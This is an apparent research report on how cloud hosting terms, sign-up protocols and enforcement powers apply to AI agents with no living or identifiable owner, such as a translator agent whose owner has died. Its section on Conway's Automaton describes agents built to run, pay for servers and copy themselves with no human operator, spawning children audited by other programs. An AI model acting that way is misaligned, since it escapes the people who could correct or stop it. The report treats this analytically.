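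As that case suggests, screening is only as reliable as the details the customer enters. The invented name in case C will pass unless it resembles a listed one, and the provider learns nothing from the result about who launched the agent. In case D there is hardly anything to screen, since "no owner" isn't on any list. A provider doesn't break a sanctions rule merely by hosting software whose owner it can't name, but it is still liable if a sanctioned person launched the agent and still has an interest in its earnings. A host could reasonably refuse case D for that reason alone, even in a country with no identification law.

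In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders can't easily trace them. Parts of it were blockchain programs that no one could any longer change or switch off. In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't block those programs, because the statute it had used covers property and the programs couldn't be owned. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

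Sanctions can still apply to ownerless agents. The Tornado Cash programs were impossible to own, since nobody could control them or keep anyone else from using them. The translator has no owner at the moment, but it could have one. Its host can switch it off, somebody could take over its code, and the money in its wallet is property like any other.

Unlike most identity checks, sanctions screening continues after sign-up, because the lists change and the prohibition applies for as long as the host provides service. A careful host may therefore check the dead man's name against a new list every week for years without learning that he has died.

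## When agents open accounts themselves, is a person still required?

Several companies invite AI agents to open hosting accounts, but nearly all of them still want a person or an organisation behind the account. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and programs on its worldwide network, lets an agent do almost everything at sign-up, but not accept the contract. A few services sell computing to anyone who controls a cryptocurrency wallet. One of them, Conway, advertises agents that need no human operator, though in February 2026 its founder was building up debt on his own credit cards to keep its servers running.

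### How an agent opens a Cloudflare account

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe launched a protocol for agents that write software and need somewhere to run it. As Cloudflare (2026) explained, such an agent needs an account, a way to pay, and an API token (a code that lets a program give Cloudflare instructions). A person first installs Stripe's software and logs in to Stripe. The protocol then has three parts:

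1. For discovery, the agent requests a machine-readable catalogue of services and picks the ones that suit its task. The person needn't have heard of any of them.
2. For authorisation, Stripe vouches for the identity of the person who logged in. If her email address already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks her to grant access to it. Otherwise Cloudflare creates an account for her and sends back credentials that the agent can use.
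3. For payment, Stripe gives Cloudflare a token with which to bill her, so the agent never sees her card number. By default the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

The agent can now start a paid subscription, register a domain name and put an application online. Cloudflare's post says that humans "must accept" the company's terms of service, but that no other human steps are needed. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four things a human still does: log in to Stripe, accept the terms, set up billing and, unrelated to the account, decide whether to merge the agent's code.

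The agent in case D, which admits to having no owner, can't get through authorisation, because Stripe has nobody to vouch for. The agent in case C would need a Stripe login in its invented name and a means of payment, which can usually be traced to a bank's records. The man in case A could have logged in and accepted the terms before he died, and the account would then keep running until his card failed. The spending limit wouldn't stop the translator, since its server costs 80 cents a day, or about $24 a month. But if the agent tried to open an account with another provider after his death, he couldn't accept that provider's terms.

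InfoQ also reports that AWS, Azure (Microsoft's cloud) and Google Cloud all require "human-driven account creation". That phrase fits their sign-up pages better than their contracts, at least for AWS and Google.

### Is the agent the customer?

In its full launch post, Cloudflare says that agents open accounts "on behalf of their users". A human must accept the terms, but Cloudflare left this out of its short summary of the launch. There, it announced that "agents can now be Cloudflare customers" and mentioned that humans can be in the loop to grant permission. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably think that Cloudflare had begun to accept ownerless agents.

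The full post is more reliable than the summary because it explains how the system works, and the system depends on a signed-in user. Stripe likewise tells its users that the agent sets up services "in accounts you own". The summary is advertising, so it would be a mistake to base a legal argument on it.

Cloudflare's contract for customers who sign up online supports the same conclusion. The April copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026) names the parties as Cloudflare and "you, or the Entity you represent", and defines an entity as a company, an organisation or another legal entity. AWS doesn't define "entity", which leaves more room to argue that a program might be one. Cloudflare's agreement takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it, uses the services or otherwise indicates acceptance, so the contract itself doesn't require a human click, although the protocol does.

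Cloudflare edited the agreement on 21 June, but according to ConductAtlas the edit only removed contact details and menus and tidied the formatting. The company has apparently opened its sign-up process to agents without changing who can be its customer.

### An hour without an owner

In June 2026, Cloudflare stopped requiring a login for short-lived accounts. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque wrote in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that sign-up pages made for people bring a background agent to a "hard stop". An agent can now put a program online and then give a human a link to claim the account. If nobody signs in and claims it within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

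Cloudflare issues temporary accounts without asking who wants them, but the agent's computer must first complete a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. In the example in Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the chain has 8,000 segments of 2,000 calculations each, or 16 million in all. The calculations make it harder to create accounts in bulk, but they don't show who is requesting them.

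Whether a person must first accept Cloudflare's terms depends on how the agent gets the account. If it uses Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, it receives a notice that continuing means accepting the terms, and no human has to see that notice. A company that builds temporary accounts into its own product must get its user's acceptance first. With Wrangler, Cloudflare may therefore host software for up to an hour before any human has accepted the terms, although a person will usually have asked the agent to write the program.

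This is the closest Cloudflare comes to accepting the agent in case D, and the clearest ownership rule at any of these companies. If two temporary accounts run identical, harmless programs and someone claims only one of them, Cloudflare deletes the other without considering how it behaved. The translator couldn't run its business this way, because its site and unfinished orders would disappear within the hour. Cloudflare's documentation also directs production use to permanent accounts.

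Anyone with the claim link can become the owner by signing in to Cloudflare or creating an account. The documentation describes no identity check at that point, so Cloudflare requires an account holder, but not necessarily one it has identified.

Other companies could drop even that requirement. Cloudflare helped launch auth.md, a scheme from the login company WorkOS that lets agents register with online services. WorkOS intends one of its registration types, "anonymous", for agents that have no user identity and are trying out a service. Linking the agent to a person later is optional, and each service chooses whether to require a person.

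Cloudflare has again put a human in charge, this time of payments. In August 2026 it announced two kinds of stablecoin wallet. Account Wallets are "designed for humans" who own or use Cloudflare accounts, and agents get Virtual Wallets with a spending cap that the human sets. Fortune (2026) reported that the human funds the wallet by bank transfer but may stay pseudonymous to the merchants her agent buys from. A merchant might therefore be unable to tell whether an agent has a private owner or none, although the money came from somebody's bank account.

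Little of this was in general use by the autumn. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reported that in August people could only reserve a name for their wallet. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that at the end of September Cloudflare was testing a related tool, which charges agents a small fee per visit, in a closed trial for eligible American buyers and sellers.

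### What hosts ask of people who bring agents

Hosting companies that try to attract agent users have mostly made the customer fully responsible for what agents do. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, rewrote its terms in June 2026 because developers were regularly giving AI tools direct access to their accounts. Under Vercel's *Terms of Service*, customers are legally bound by what these tools do on their behalf and must pay any costs the tools incur. Customers also agree that the tools are "electronic agents" under UETA.

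Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) considers a customer whose tool has run up a large bill without her knowledge. She is still responsible for the access she granted. Vercel's reason, which seems fair, is that it can't work out afterwards what she knew. Its terms, like AWS's, therefore allow a customer to have no idea what her agent is doing, but there must still be a customer who can pay.

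Vercel is stricter than AWS about who the customer is. An account holder must certify being "a person at least 16 years of age". Companies can also be customers, and Vercel surely accepts ones less than 16 years old, so the requirement most naturally refers to the human who completes the sign-up. The agent in case D can't honestly certify that it meets this requirement.

The terms also require the account's email address to "maintain a responsive user at all times". Of all the clauses at these agent-friendly hosts, this one comes closest to requiring the account holder to stay alive. A lawyer for the dead man's translator might argue that an agent that reads and answers the email is a responsive user, but the argument is weak because Vercel distinguishes users, who have their own logins, from the tools they connect. Still, the clause prohibits being unreachable, so a living owner who ignores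 his email also breaks it.

Cloudways, a hosting service owned by DigitalOcean, sells ready-made hosting for OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source programs for running agents. The terms that Cloudways (2026) published in October make the customer solely responsible for everything the agent does, "whether autonomous or triggered", including any skills it teaches itself. The customer must also provide oversight appropriate to the task, which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications.

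Google's clause on supervising agents could be read as only deciding who bears a loss. Cloudways' terms are harder to read that way because they list things the customer has to do. An agent that translates documents for $1.50 each may need very little oversight, but the dead man provides none. If he had rented from Cloudways, his account would probably have breached its terms some time after his death. The account of the man who set up an agent two years ago and forgot about it would probably be in breach too.

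A Cloudways customer also has to provide a key from a language model company, which bills the customer directly. The translator would therefore need two accounts in good standing, each with its own terms.

NEAR AI, which rents out AI models and protected virtual machines, has the loosest sign-up of the three. Its terms, updated in late October, let a customer open an account by connecting a cryptocurrency wallet, without even giving an email address (NEAR AI, 2026). The company says it may be unable to tell whether a customer who pays through the wallet is an individual or an organisation. But customers must be able to form a binding contract, and anyone who registers warrants that they are at least 18. NEAR AI may also require identity checks.

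The agent in case D could probably connect a wallet, but it couldn't truthfully make those promises. NEAR AI's contract requires an adult, although its sign-up process may never detect that there isn't one. AWS's contract doesn't require a human, even though its sign-up process is designed for one.

NEAR AI also lets customers pay by staking, which means locking up tokens on the NEAR blockchain. This could matter to an agent whose owner has died. The network's rewards on the locked tokens go straight to NEAR AI, and the customer receives credits for running models. The tokens still belong to the customer, and the credits normally don't expire.

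If the man in case A had staked enough before he died, the credits from his stake could keep paying his translator's model bill indefinitely, with no card for a bank to freeze. NEAR AI can change the rate at which credits build up, so this isn't guaranteed to last.

None of these three companies explicitly addresses agents that start other agents, but Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, does. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* make a user solely responsible for her agents, for any agents they create, and for what all of them do on the platform without specific instructions. Under general contract law, it is hard to trace a third-generation agent back to a person. Circle's clause would avoid that difficulty, as long as a user agreed to the terms at the start.

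### Servers for anyone with a wallet

By contrast, Sigil Wen, the creator of Conway Research's *Automaton*, wants agents to buy what they need without asking a human for credentials. The open-source program appeared in early 2026. Its README (introductory document) defines an automaton as an agent that runs continuously and improves and copies itself, with "No human operator required". Under the same definition, an automaton that cannot pay stops existing.

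When someone starts an automaton, it creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain and uses it to sign in and obtain a key for Conway Cloud, the project's own hosting service. It then pays for servers, language models and domain names in stablecoins through x402, a standard that uses an old and almost unused web code meaning "payment required" to let a program pay for a service when requesting it. When an automaton's balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops if the balance reaches zero.

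Conway calls its cloud "infrastructure where the customer is AI" and promises that no human is needed to set up an account. If the translator moved there, the agent in case D would not have to declare anything awkward.

But an automaton with "no human operator" can still have a person overseeing it. The setup program prompts for a name, a first set of instructions and a creator's address. The creator can check the automaton's status, read its logs and add money, and has "full audit rights" over every change it makes to its own code. The automaton's built-in rules, which it can't edit, also include those rights and state that it owes strangers nothing. An automaton with an attentive creator therefore isn't ownerless in any useful sense, because somebody launched it, chose its purpose and is watching it. If the creator died, the automaton would become ownerless and keep running as before.

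Copies are a harder case. A successful automaton can rent another server, fund a new wallet, write instructions for a "child" and leave it to run. The child inherits the built-in rules, including the creator's right to audit it. According to the README, an agent's first instructions come from its creator. A child's first instructions come from its parent, so on that reading the "creator" with the right to audit the child is another program.

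### Who is paying for the machines?

In a note in the README, Wen writes that he has bought more "baremetal servers" (whole physical machines) for Conway Cloud, which hosts the automatons. It's unclear from the note who owns the hardware, because he doesn't name a data centre and people in the hosting trade also talk of buying a server when they rent one by the month.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of a February interview, reports that Wen was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents were using them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He had announced no company behind the project. The credits and cards suggest he was renting at least part of the capacity from another provider, presumably in his own name.

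So an identified customer reappears one level down. The provider that sold Wen the credits had a customer, a man with a bank-issued card, and probably had no reason to think about automatons. Somebody must also hold an account with the companies that supply the Claude and GPT models Conway offers, because nobody can simply download and run those models.

This will be true of wallet-paid hosting in general, because someone always owns or leases the hardware. But that person is more like the agent's landlord than its owner. Under clauses like AWS's, Wen would have to answer to his provider for whatever the automatons did with the provider's servers, but he doesn't choose their work or take responsibility for the promises they make to clients. The provider can treat an abandoned automaton as another program on a customer's account, but a client who receives a bad translation may have nobody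 to complain to.

It also means that an automaton depends on a person it may deal with only by paying rent. If Wen's cards had stopped working and he had found no other money, an automaton could have lost its server even with a full wallet. This would be the same as case A, except that the failed payments would be the landlord's rather than the dead man's.

### May a customer rent the servers out again?

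Whether someone in Wen's position may resell computing depends on the provider. Vercel forbids customers to resell its services, rent them out or make them available to third parties. NEAR AI also bans resale, but lets customers build applications on its service for their own clients. Each client must be an individual or an entity with a written agreement, so an ownerless agent wouldn't qualify. A business like Conway would break Vercel's rule just by operating, and would break NEAR AI's by reselling the computing.

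Many other providers accept resellers, and the American draft rule on identity checks would have covered those resellers. If Conway rented from Google, Google's rule about a monitored communications channel could well apply, since Conway would mainly be hosting other people's content. If it did, somebody would have to be reachable.

Wen hasn't named his provider, so we can't tell whether his arrangement was allowed. If he owns the machines and rents only floor space and electricity, a cloud company's ban on resale wouldn't apply to him.

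A ban on resale applies to the reseller, not the agent. An automaton that had paid for its server and harmed nobody could still lose it because Wen had no right to resell it, much as a blameless subtenant can lose a flat. The same could happen to an automaton with a living owner, so the ban isn't aimed at ownerless software.

### Do the automatons cover their costs?

There is very little evidence that automatons make money. In the February interview, Wen said thousands were running but was vague about which ones were profitable. He explained that an agent with a method that makes money, for instance on a prediction market, has no more reason to advertise it than a human trader has. He expected most to fail and a few to do very well. That may be right, but he gave no income figures and nobody can check methods that are kept secret, so his account is poor evidence of profit.

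Wen's credit cards show that a person was financing the growth. The automatons weren't necessarily losing money, because they could have been paying Conway in stablecoins while Wen paid his provider by card and waited to convert the proceeds.

An automaton's survival proves little either, because Conway's software checks its balance but not where the money came from. The README's example top-up is $5. The translator loses 18 cents a day when business is slow, so a $5 gift would keep it running for nearly four weeks even if its business didn't improve.

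The wallets' transactions are on a public blockchain, which could provide better evidence. Anyone who knew which wallets belonged to creators and which to paying clients could separate gifts from earnings and test Qu and colleagues' break-even condition directly. Conway's README doesn't include this breakdown. The models it lists have since been superseded, so an automaton started today might do better than those Wen described in February.

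## What triggers enforcement when nobody complains?

Neither AWS nor Google Cloud publishes a rule that triggers enforcement when an agent has no owner. Both can act without a complaint, usually because a payment has failed or an account looks fraudulent or hacked. The well-behaved translator gives them little reason to act, but without an owner, its payment card is more likely to stop working and an intruder is more likely to get in unnoticed. Either company can also end the agreement for no reason on 30 days' notice.

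If nobody complains about what a server did to them, the provider has to rely mostly on its own records of payments, log-ins and traffic.

### Powers that need no complaint

AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that one of the grounds in its agreement applies. It doesn't have to prove that anything has gone wrong. Google Cloud's mid-2025 terms gave Google similar powers, which it extended on 2 September 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) reproduces the clauses from before and after that change.

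| Ground | AWS, June 2026 | Google Cloud, mid-2025 terms with the September 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | May suspend | May suspend |
| Risk of non-payment, before any bill is late | May bill more often | May bill more often or require prepaid credits. May also suspend a customer who pays by a method such as bank transfer |
| Suspected fraud | May bill more often, or suspend if the use "could be fraudulent" | May bill more often or require prepaid credits if there is a risk of dishonesty |
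| Security | May suspend for a security risk or possible harm to its systems or other customers | May suspend at once to protect its systems or other customers, or if it suspects that an outsider has got in |
| Possible liability | May suspend if the use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability | No such general ground |
| Breach | May suspend for a material breach | May suspend if the customer doesn't correct an acceptable-use violation within 24 hours, or at once for some other breaches |
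| Breach that can't be cured | May terminate at once | May terminate at once (new in September 2026) |
| The law | May terminate at once to comply with the law or a government request | May suspend or terminate at once if it reasonably believes the law requires it |
| No reason | May terminate on 30 days' notice | May terminate on 30 days' notice |

Google can now suspend a customer who has never missed a payment if it reasonably determines that there is a risk of non-payment. This new power covers only payment methods, such as bank transfers, where authorisation comes some time after the customer starts the payment. The dead man in case A may have paid promptly for years, but once Google learned of his death, it could reasonably expect his bank to freeze the money. Dying isn't a breach, but it would be evidence that the next bill might go unpaid. If he paid by card, this power probably wouldn't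 apply.

Before September, Google's general breach clause gave customers 30 days to cure a material breach. Google can now end the agreement at once if it reasonably determines that the breach is incurable. This could be a problem for the agents that signed up by themselves (cases C and D), because each party to Google Cloud's terms warrants that it has "full power and authority" to enter the agreement. If software can't make contracts, it can't make that warranty true by correcting its account details. The translator in case A would first have to commit some other breach. Most of the breaches it might plausibly commit, such as storing a file it had no right to copy, can be cured by deleting something.

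AWS's ground about liability is the easiest to stretch to an ownerless agent. Suppose a client relies on an AI translator's bad translation of a lease and loses money. If the translator had a living owner, she would probably sue him. Without one, she might sue AWS, which might have nobody to reimburse its legal costs. AWS could therefore argue that hosting the translator exposes it to liability.

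That argument has some merit, but the clause concerns the customer's *use* of the services, and translating leases is no riskier after the owner's death than before it. His death mainly affects who is left to pay. AWS would also have to find out that he had died, and the risk of a lawsuit doesn't help it do that.

A provider that discovered an ownerless agent and disliked it could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, without relying on any of these arguments. Both companies have that right against every customer on their standard terms, including those with living owners and clean records, so it doesn't show that they forbid ownerless agents.

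### Failed and disputed payments

A failed payment would most likely end the dead man's account. Each month AWS would try to charge his card about $24 for the translator's server. If the charge failed, AWS might try any other valid payment method on the account. A second card from another bank might keep working until that bank also learned of his death. After that, AWS could suspend the account and charge interest of 1.5% a month on the unpaid bill.

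A well-behaved agent doesn't meet this trigger until it misses a payment, at which point it is no longer well-behaved. Having no owner makes a missed payment more likely, however much the agent earns, because AWS charges the card on file and there is no owner to replace that card when it expires. A forgetful owner's card can expire too, but he can get a new one when he finds that his website is down.

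More frequent billing wouldn't be much of a problem for the translator, since it takes in money every day and owes only 80 cents a day in rent. Google can also require prepaid credits, which could be harder because someone, or some software with access to the billing page, would have to buy them using a payment method that Google accepts.

Disputed payments are a less obvious risk. An executor who doesn't know about the translator might find an unfamiliar monthly charge on the dead man's statements and ask his bank to reverse it. Google's terms don't count a bill as late if the customer disputes it with Google in good faith before the due date, but that wouldn't cover a reversal through the bank weeks later. To the provider, it would look as though a reliable customer had suddenly refused to pay. Such a reversal is more likely when the owner has died, because he was probably the only person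 who knew what the charge was for.

### Sign-up checks and requests for documents

Providers publish little about how they assess the risk of new customers, probably because fraudsters would read it too. AWS's sign-up instructions describe a phone call or text message with a code for the applicant to enter, and hosts such as DigitalOcean also rely on the applicant's payment details.

Like most identity laws, these checks mainly hinder the agents that open their own accounts. The invented name in case C might not match the name on the card, which a provider could reasonably treat as a sign of fraud. The agent in case D might have no card. A person with no bank account would have some of the same difficulties.

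A provider may also ask for documents long after sign-up. In June 2018 Google suspended, without warning, a project that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*. The anonymous customer wrote on Medium that Google had flagged possible suspicious activity and wanted the billing owner to prove his identity and his ownership of the payment card. Google would delete the project if he didn't do so within three business days. The following month, Google announced changes meant to prevent or delay such suspensions.

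Suspicious activity triggered the 2018 suspension, and the customer needed a living cardholder to clear it up. The customer asked what would have happened if the cardholder had been on leave. In case A, the translator's cardholder is dead and can never respond. A false alarm that would inconvenience an ordinary customer for an afternoon could therefore shut down an ownerless agent for good, even if Google never suspects that the cardholder is dead.

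### Break-ins and unusual spending

A hacked server can cause trouble for a provider even if the customer is honest. AWS may suspend an account that poses a security risk, and Google may suspend one if it suspects unauthorised access by an outsider. When AWS finds that a user's credentials have leaked, it also applies a standard restriction to them that blocks certain actions without shutting down the whole account.

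Somebody could break into even a well-behaved AI translator's server, and this is more likely if nobody installs security updates, as on many abandoned machines. The translator might install them itself, and a capable agent could well be more diligent about this than the average owner of a small website. So the lack of an owner raises the risk mainly for agents without the means to maintain their own servers.

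Intruders often use stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which takes a lot of computing power and leaves the account holder with the bill. Google Cloud's terms forbid mining without prior written approval, and as of 2024 its help pages had a section for customers asking why Google had flagged their project for it. If someone used the dead man's account to rent twenty large machines, the monthly bill could go from $24 to thousands of dollars. A living owner might spot this on his card statement, but nobody is reading the dead man's statements, so the provider would probably notice first. By then the account would owe more than the translator could pay.

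The translator's spending probably wouldn't look unusual, because its rent is the same every day. An agent that grew quickly by copying itself onto new machines would stand out more. Its provider could also limit how much it may rent without suspending it. The Stack (2026) reports that the hosting company Railway blamed a 2023 incident on Google, accusing Google of automatically lowering Railway's quota and then refusing to raise it again.

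The provider might also mistake a helpful person for an intruder. If the dead man's niece finds his password and logs in from her own laptop to put his affairs in order, the provider sees a log-in from an unfamiliar device to an account that nobody has visited for two years. Google could suspend the account on suspicion of unauthorised access, and the translator would lose its server. Strictly speaking, Google might be right, since nobody has yet given the niece authority.

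### When the provider also supplies the model

A host that only rents out a server doesn't normally read what the software on it is writing. It can see much more if it also supplies the language model. Google Cloud's documentation describes how it monitors use of its own ordinary models:

1. Automated classifiers look for signs that a customer has broken the acceptable-use or generative AI policies.
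2. If they find something suspicious that needs further investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts and store them for up to 90 days.
3. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation.
4. Google may suspend or terminate access if the customer doesn't address the behaviour, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

Google more closely monitors the models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. It logs all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days, unless the model's supplier has approved an exemption.

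The translator could set off this trigger without doing anything wrong, because its prompts consist largely of other people's documents. A novelist might send it a thriller in which a character builds a bomb, or a lawyer might need threatening letters translated as evidence. A classifier could flag either one. This risk doesn't depend on ownership, since a translation bureau with a full staff would face it too. But the bureau could explain the thriller when a Google employee asked, while the translator could do so only if the question went to a mailbox it could read.

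A separate rule could stop an ownerless agent from upgrading. Before anyone can use the Advanced AI models in a project, a user must accept an addendum and acknowledge that they are acting for their organisation and have authority to bind it. The agent in case D can't truthfully do that. In case A, the translator could keep using its existing model, but if Google retired that model and offered only Advanced AI ones, the translator would have nobody to accept the addendum for it.

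If the translator gets its model from a company other than its host, that company may monitor the prompts and close the translator's account. The server would then keep running without a model to translate.

### Orders from a government

A provider may also act because a court or government agency tells it to. AWS's terms let it act on "requests of governmental entities" as well as legal orders. A well-behaved translator would seldom attract either. Having no owner might make an order slightly more likely, because nobody is filing tax returns or company paperwork for it and an official could eventually take an interest. If a country passed a law requiring a responsible person behind every agent, both providers could enforce it without changing their terms.

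### Paying customers cut off by mistake

On 19 May 2026, an automated Google Cloud action suspended the production account of Railway, which runs applications for about three million users. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's own account, calls the suspension incorrect and says the same action affected many other accounts. The Stack reports that Railway was spending about $2 million a month with Google.

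The suspension stopped Railway's machines at Google, and within about half an hour it began to affect customers whose applications ran on Railway's own servers or on those it rented from AWS. Railway's network relied on a system at Google to locate each application, so when the stored routes expired, visitors could no longer reach applications that were still running. The outage lasted about eight hours.

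It's still unclear why Google suspended Railway's account. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had found a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned the affected users. Railway's engineers insist that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) notes that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

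Google's quick reversal supports Railway's claim that the suspension was a mistake. But Railway runs other people's software, so one of its users may really have been mining, and Google's error may have been to suspend the whole platform for it.

Railway got its account back because it had people to object. Its engineers identified the suspension at 22:19, filed a top-priority ticket three minutes later and contacted their account manager, and Google restored access at 22:29. But according to Khanduri and De Arkland, the disks, computing and network each needed separate recovery, and the first machines began to come back about three hours later.

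The translator has no account manager, and it can't file a ticket if its only server is off. According to its 2024 help pages, Google Cloud took appeals from suspended customers through its online console and promised a reply within two business days. That works well enough for a person with a laptop, but the translator would need someone else to submit the appeal. So even if providers wrongly suspend ownerless agents no more often than other customers, those suspensions will probably become permanent more often.

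A provider can delete a customer's account by mistake, without enforcing any rule. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. ITPro's *Google Cloud blames “combination of rare issues” for customer's mysterious outage* describes the week-long disruption that followed. Google hadn't suspected UniSuper of anything. According to its explanation, quoted by The Stack, its staff had left a setting blank, which gave the service a fixed term and automatic deletion at the end of it. The disappearance of an ownerless agent therefore wouldn't by itself show that its provider had objected to it.

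### How often does this happen?

Neither AWS nor Google seems to publish how often it suspends paying customers on its own initiative, or how many of those suspensions turn out to be wrong. Google Cloud's guide for resellers says suspensions by Google over possible violations of its terms happen "in rare cases", but gives no number. If a company has millions of customers, suspensions could affect a tiny share of them and still happen every day.

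European law requires many hosting companies to report each year on how they moderate content. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) and *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) from Advanced Hosting, a smaller infrastructure host, both cover all of 2025. Companies must count the actions they take against illegal content and content that breaks their terms, and describe the accuracy of any automated tools they use for this. Suspensions over a failed card or a suspicious log-in matter most to the translator, but they aren't content moderation, so even a complete set of these reports needn't include them.

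Reports from agents and their operators don't fill the gap. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife, a blogger who claims to be an AI agent, describes losing accounts on two publishing platforms, dev.to and Zenn, without an explanation. The platforms may have removed it for being an AI agent, but they might also have taken it for a spammer, since it had been posting regularly on dev.to for about a month. Plenty of people also lose accounts without being told why. The anecdote doesn't involve a cloud host, and the agent may well have had an owner, since its budget of $30 a day presumably came from somebody.

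### Does anything look for a missing owner?

AWS may suspend a company that has dissolved, but only once it knows about the dissolution, and it doesn't appear to say publicly that it routinely checks company registers or death records. Google's mid-2025 terms gave it a comparable power to terminate a customer that "ceases its business operations". Those words were gone from the clause by June 2026, apparently removed along with Google's right to terminate for insolvency.

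Google's clause on inactive projects comes closest to a test for an absent owner. Under the mid-2025 terms, Google Cloud may stop serving a project on 30 days' notice if, for 60 days, the project has incurred no fees and either the customer hasn't opened the administration console or the project has had no network traffic. The translator's owner is dead and can't open the console, so the project meets the console condition however busy the translator is. The clause is evidently meant to remove abandoned projects that cost Google money and earn it nothing. Google's terms still had a section on inactivity in September 2026. If the fee condition hasn't changed, the translator's 80 cents a day keeps the clause from applying, even if nobody has logged in for years.

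## What happens when the account holder never answers?

An account holder's silence matters little until the provider needs an answer. AWS treats an email as received once it has sent it, so its deadlines apply even if the customer is dead. If the email reports abuse, AWS may suspend the account after 24 hours and end the agreement about a month later. If AWS never sends such an email, a server can run for years without anyone looking at it, as long as something keeps paying the bill.

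### When an email counts as received

A deemed notice clause in a contract treats a message as received at a fixed moment, whether or not anybody reads it. AWS can notify a customer by posting on its website or by emailing the address on the account. A posted notice takes effect when AWS posts it, and an emailed notice takes effect when AWS sends it, "whether or not you actually receive the email."

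Customers must give notice to AWS by fax, hand-delivered letter, courier, or registered or certified mail. A couriered letter takes effect one business day after the customer sends it, and a registered one after three. DigitalOcean also requires customers to send notice by certified mail or FedEx, though its own emails count as notice when sent.

Providers have a fair reason for such terms, because a company with millions of customers can't prove that each of them read a message, and a spammer could otherwise delay a suspension by not opening his email. The terms are much harsher on the dead man in case A, who will miss every message. His estate inherits the contract, including the email address for notices, so an email to his inbox probably counts as notice to the estate. In case B, it's doubtful that notice to a company that no longer exists has any legal effect, but nobody is likely to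 raise the point unless someone restores the company to the register.

AWS expects customers to check its website regularly for new terms. If a server left running counts as continued use by the estate, and so as acceptance of those terms, AWS could, for example, start requiring customers to confirm their contact details every year, and this would bind the estate even if nobody had seen the change. Australian consumers and small businesses get slightly more protection because AWS must notify them by email or similar means 30 days before a change that is materially bad for them, but an unread email would satisfy that rule.

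### Does silence break any rule?

AWS's agreement contains no general duty to reply, so a customer could ignore every price notice and newsletter for ten years and still comply. Customers must, however, supply tax information that AWS reasonably needs and help remedy violations of the acceptable-use policy. DigitalOcean's customers must help it investigate security incidents that their accounts caused. DigitalOcean's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires anyone who sends bulk email to be able to prove within 72 hours that the recipients agreed to receive it. The bulk email rule doesn't affect the translator, which writes only to its clients.

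So at these two companies, failing to reply is a breach only when there is something to reply to. But a provider that suspects abuse may treat silence as evidence. DataPacket, a small host, tells customers that if they don't communicate, it "must assume the abuse is still occurring". That is a sensible guess about spammers, who have little to gain by replying, but it would be wrong about an AI translator that deleted the offending file within a minute and had no access to its dead owner's inbox.

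If a customer doesn't answer a notice, AWS can end the agreement after 30 days in either of two ways. It may terminate if the customer is in material breach and doesn't cure the breach within 30 days of receiving notice. An emailed notice counts as received when AWS sends it. If AWS has already suspended the account, it may terminate once the problem behind the suspension has gone unremedied for 30 days, or without waiting if the problem can't be remedied.

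What happens to the customer's data depends on how AWS ends the agreement. When AWS terminates without cause, it gives 30 days' notice and then doesn't delete the data for another 30 days. It makes no such promise when it terminates for cause. The translator's files are therefore safer if AWS ends the agreement because it doesn't want an ownerless customer than if it terminates for cause because nobody answered a small query.

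### One unanswered complaint, day by day

Suppose the man in case A died in November 2026. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, his host emails him about a novel that a client uploaded to the translator. The publisher has complained that the copy infringes its copyright. The email goes to the man's private inbox, which the translator can't read.

On its support site, AWS warns that it might block a customer's resources or suspend the account if the customer doesn't respond to an abuse notice within 24 hours. Google Cloud asks customers to deal with violations "promptly" without giving a deadline, but its contract allows it to suspend a customer who hasn't corrected an acceptable-use violation within 24 hours. Google Cloud marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, according to its *Project suspension guidelines*.

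DigitalOcean forwards copyright complaints to the customer. If the customer doesn't act, DigitalOcean may disable the whole server, because it can't remove individual files. The policy sets no deadline, but Acatawake, a customer asking for help on the company's forum, quoted a notice that allowed three days.

The *Digital Services Act* page of Hetzner, a large German host, describes a slower procedure. The company asks the customer to remove the content and send a statement by a "reasonable deadline". If he doesn't, he gets an automated reminder. After an employee looks at the content, Hetzner may lock the server's IP address, the number by which other computers reach it. Hetzner doesn't publish a standard number of days. In *Alleged Netscan Hetzner* (2025), a customer describes receiving a query about suspicious network traffic on 24 December, with a block threatened for the 27th, which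 suggests about three days.

| Host | First deadline | What the host may do next | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Tuesday 2 February | Block the server or suspend the account | End the agreement from 4 March, with no promise to keep the data |
| Google Cloud | Tuesday 2 February under the contract | Suspend the project and shut down its software | Mark it for deletion in early November and delete it in early December |
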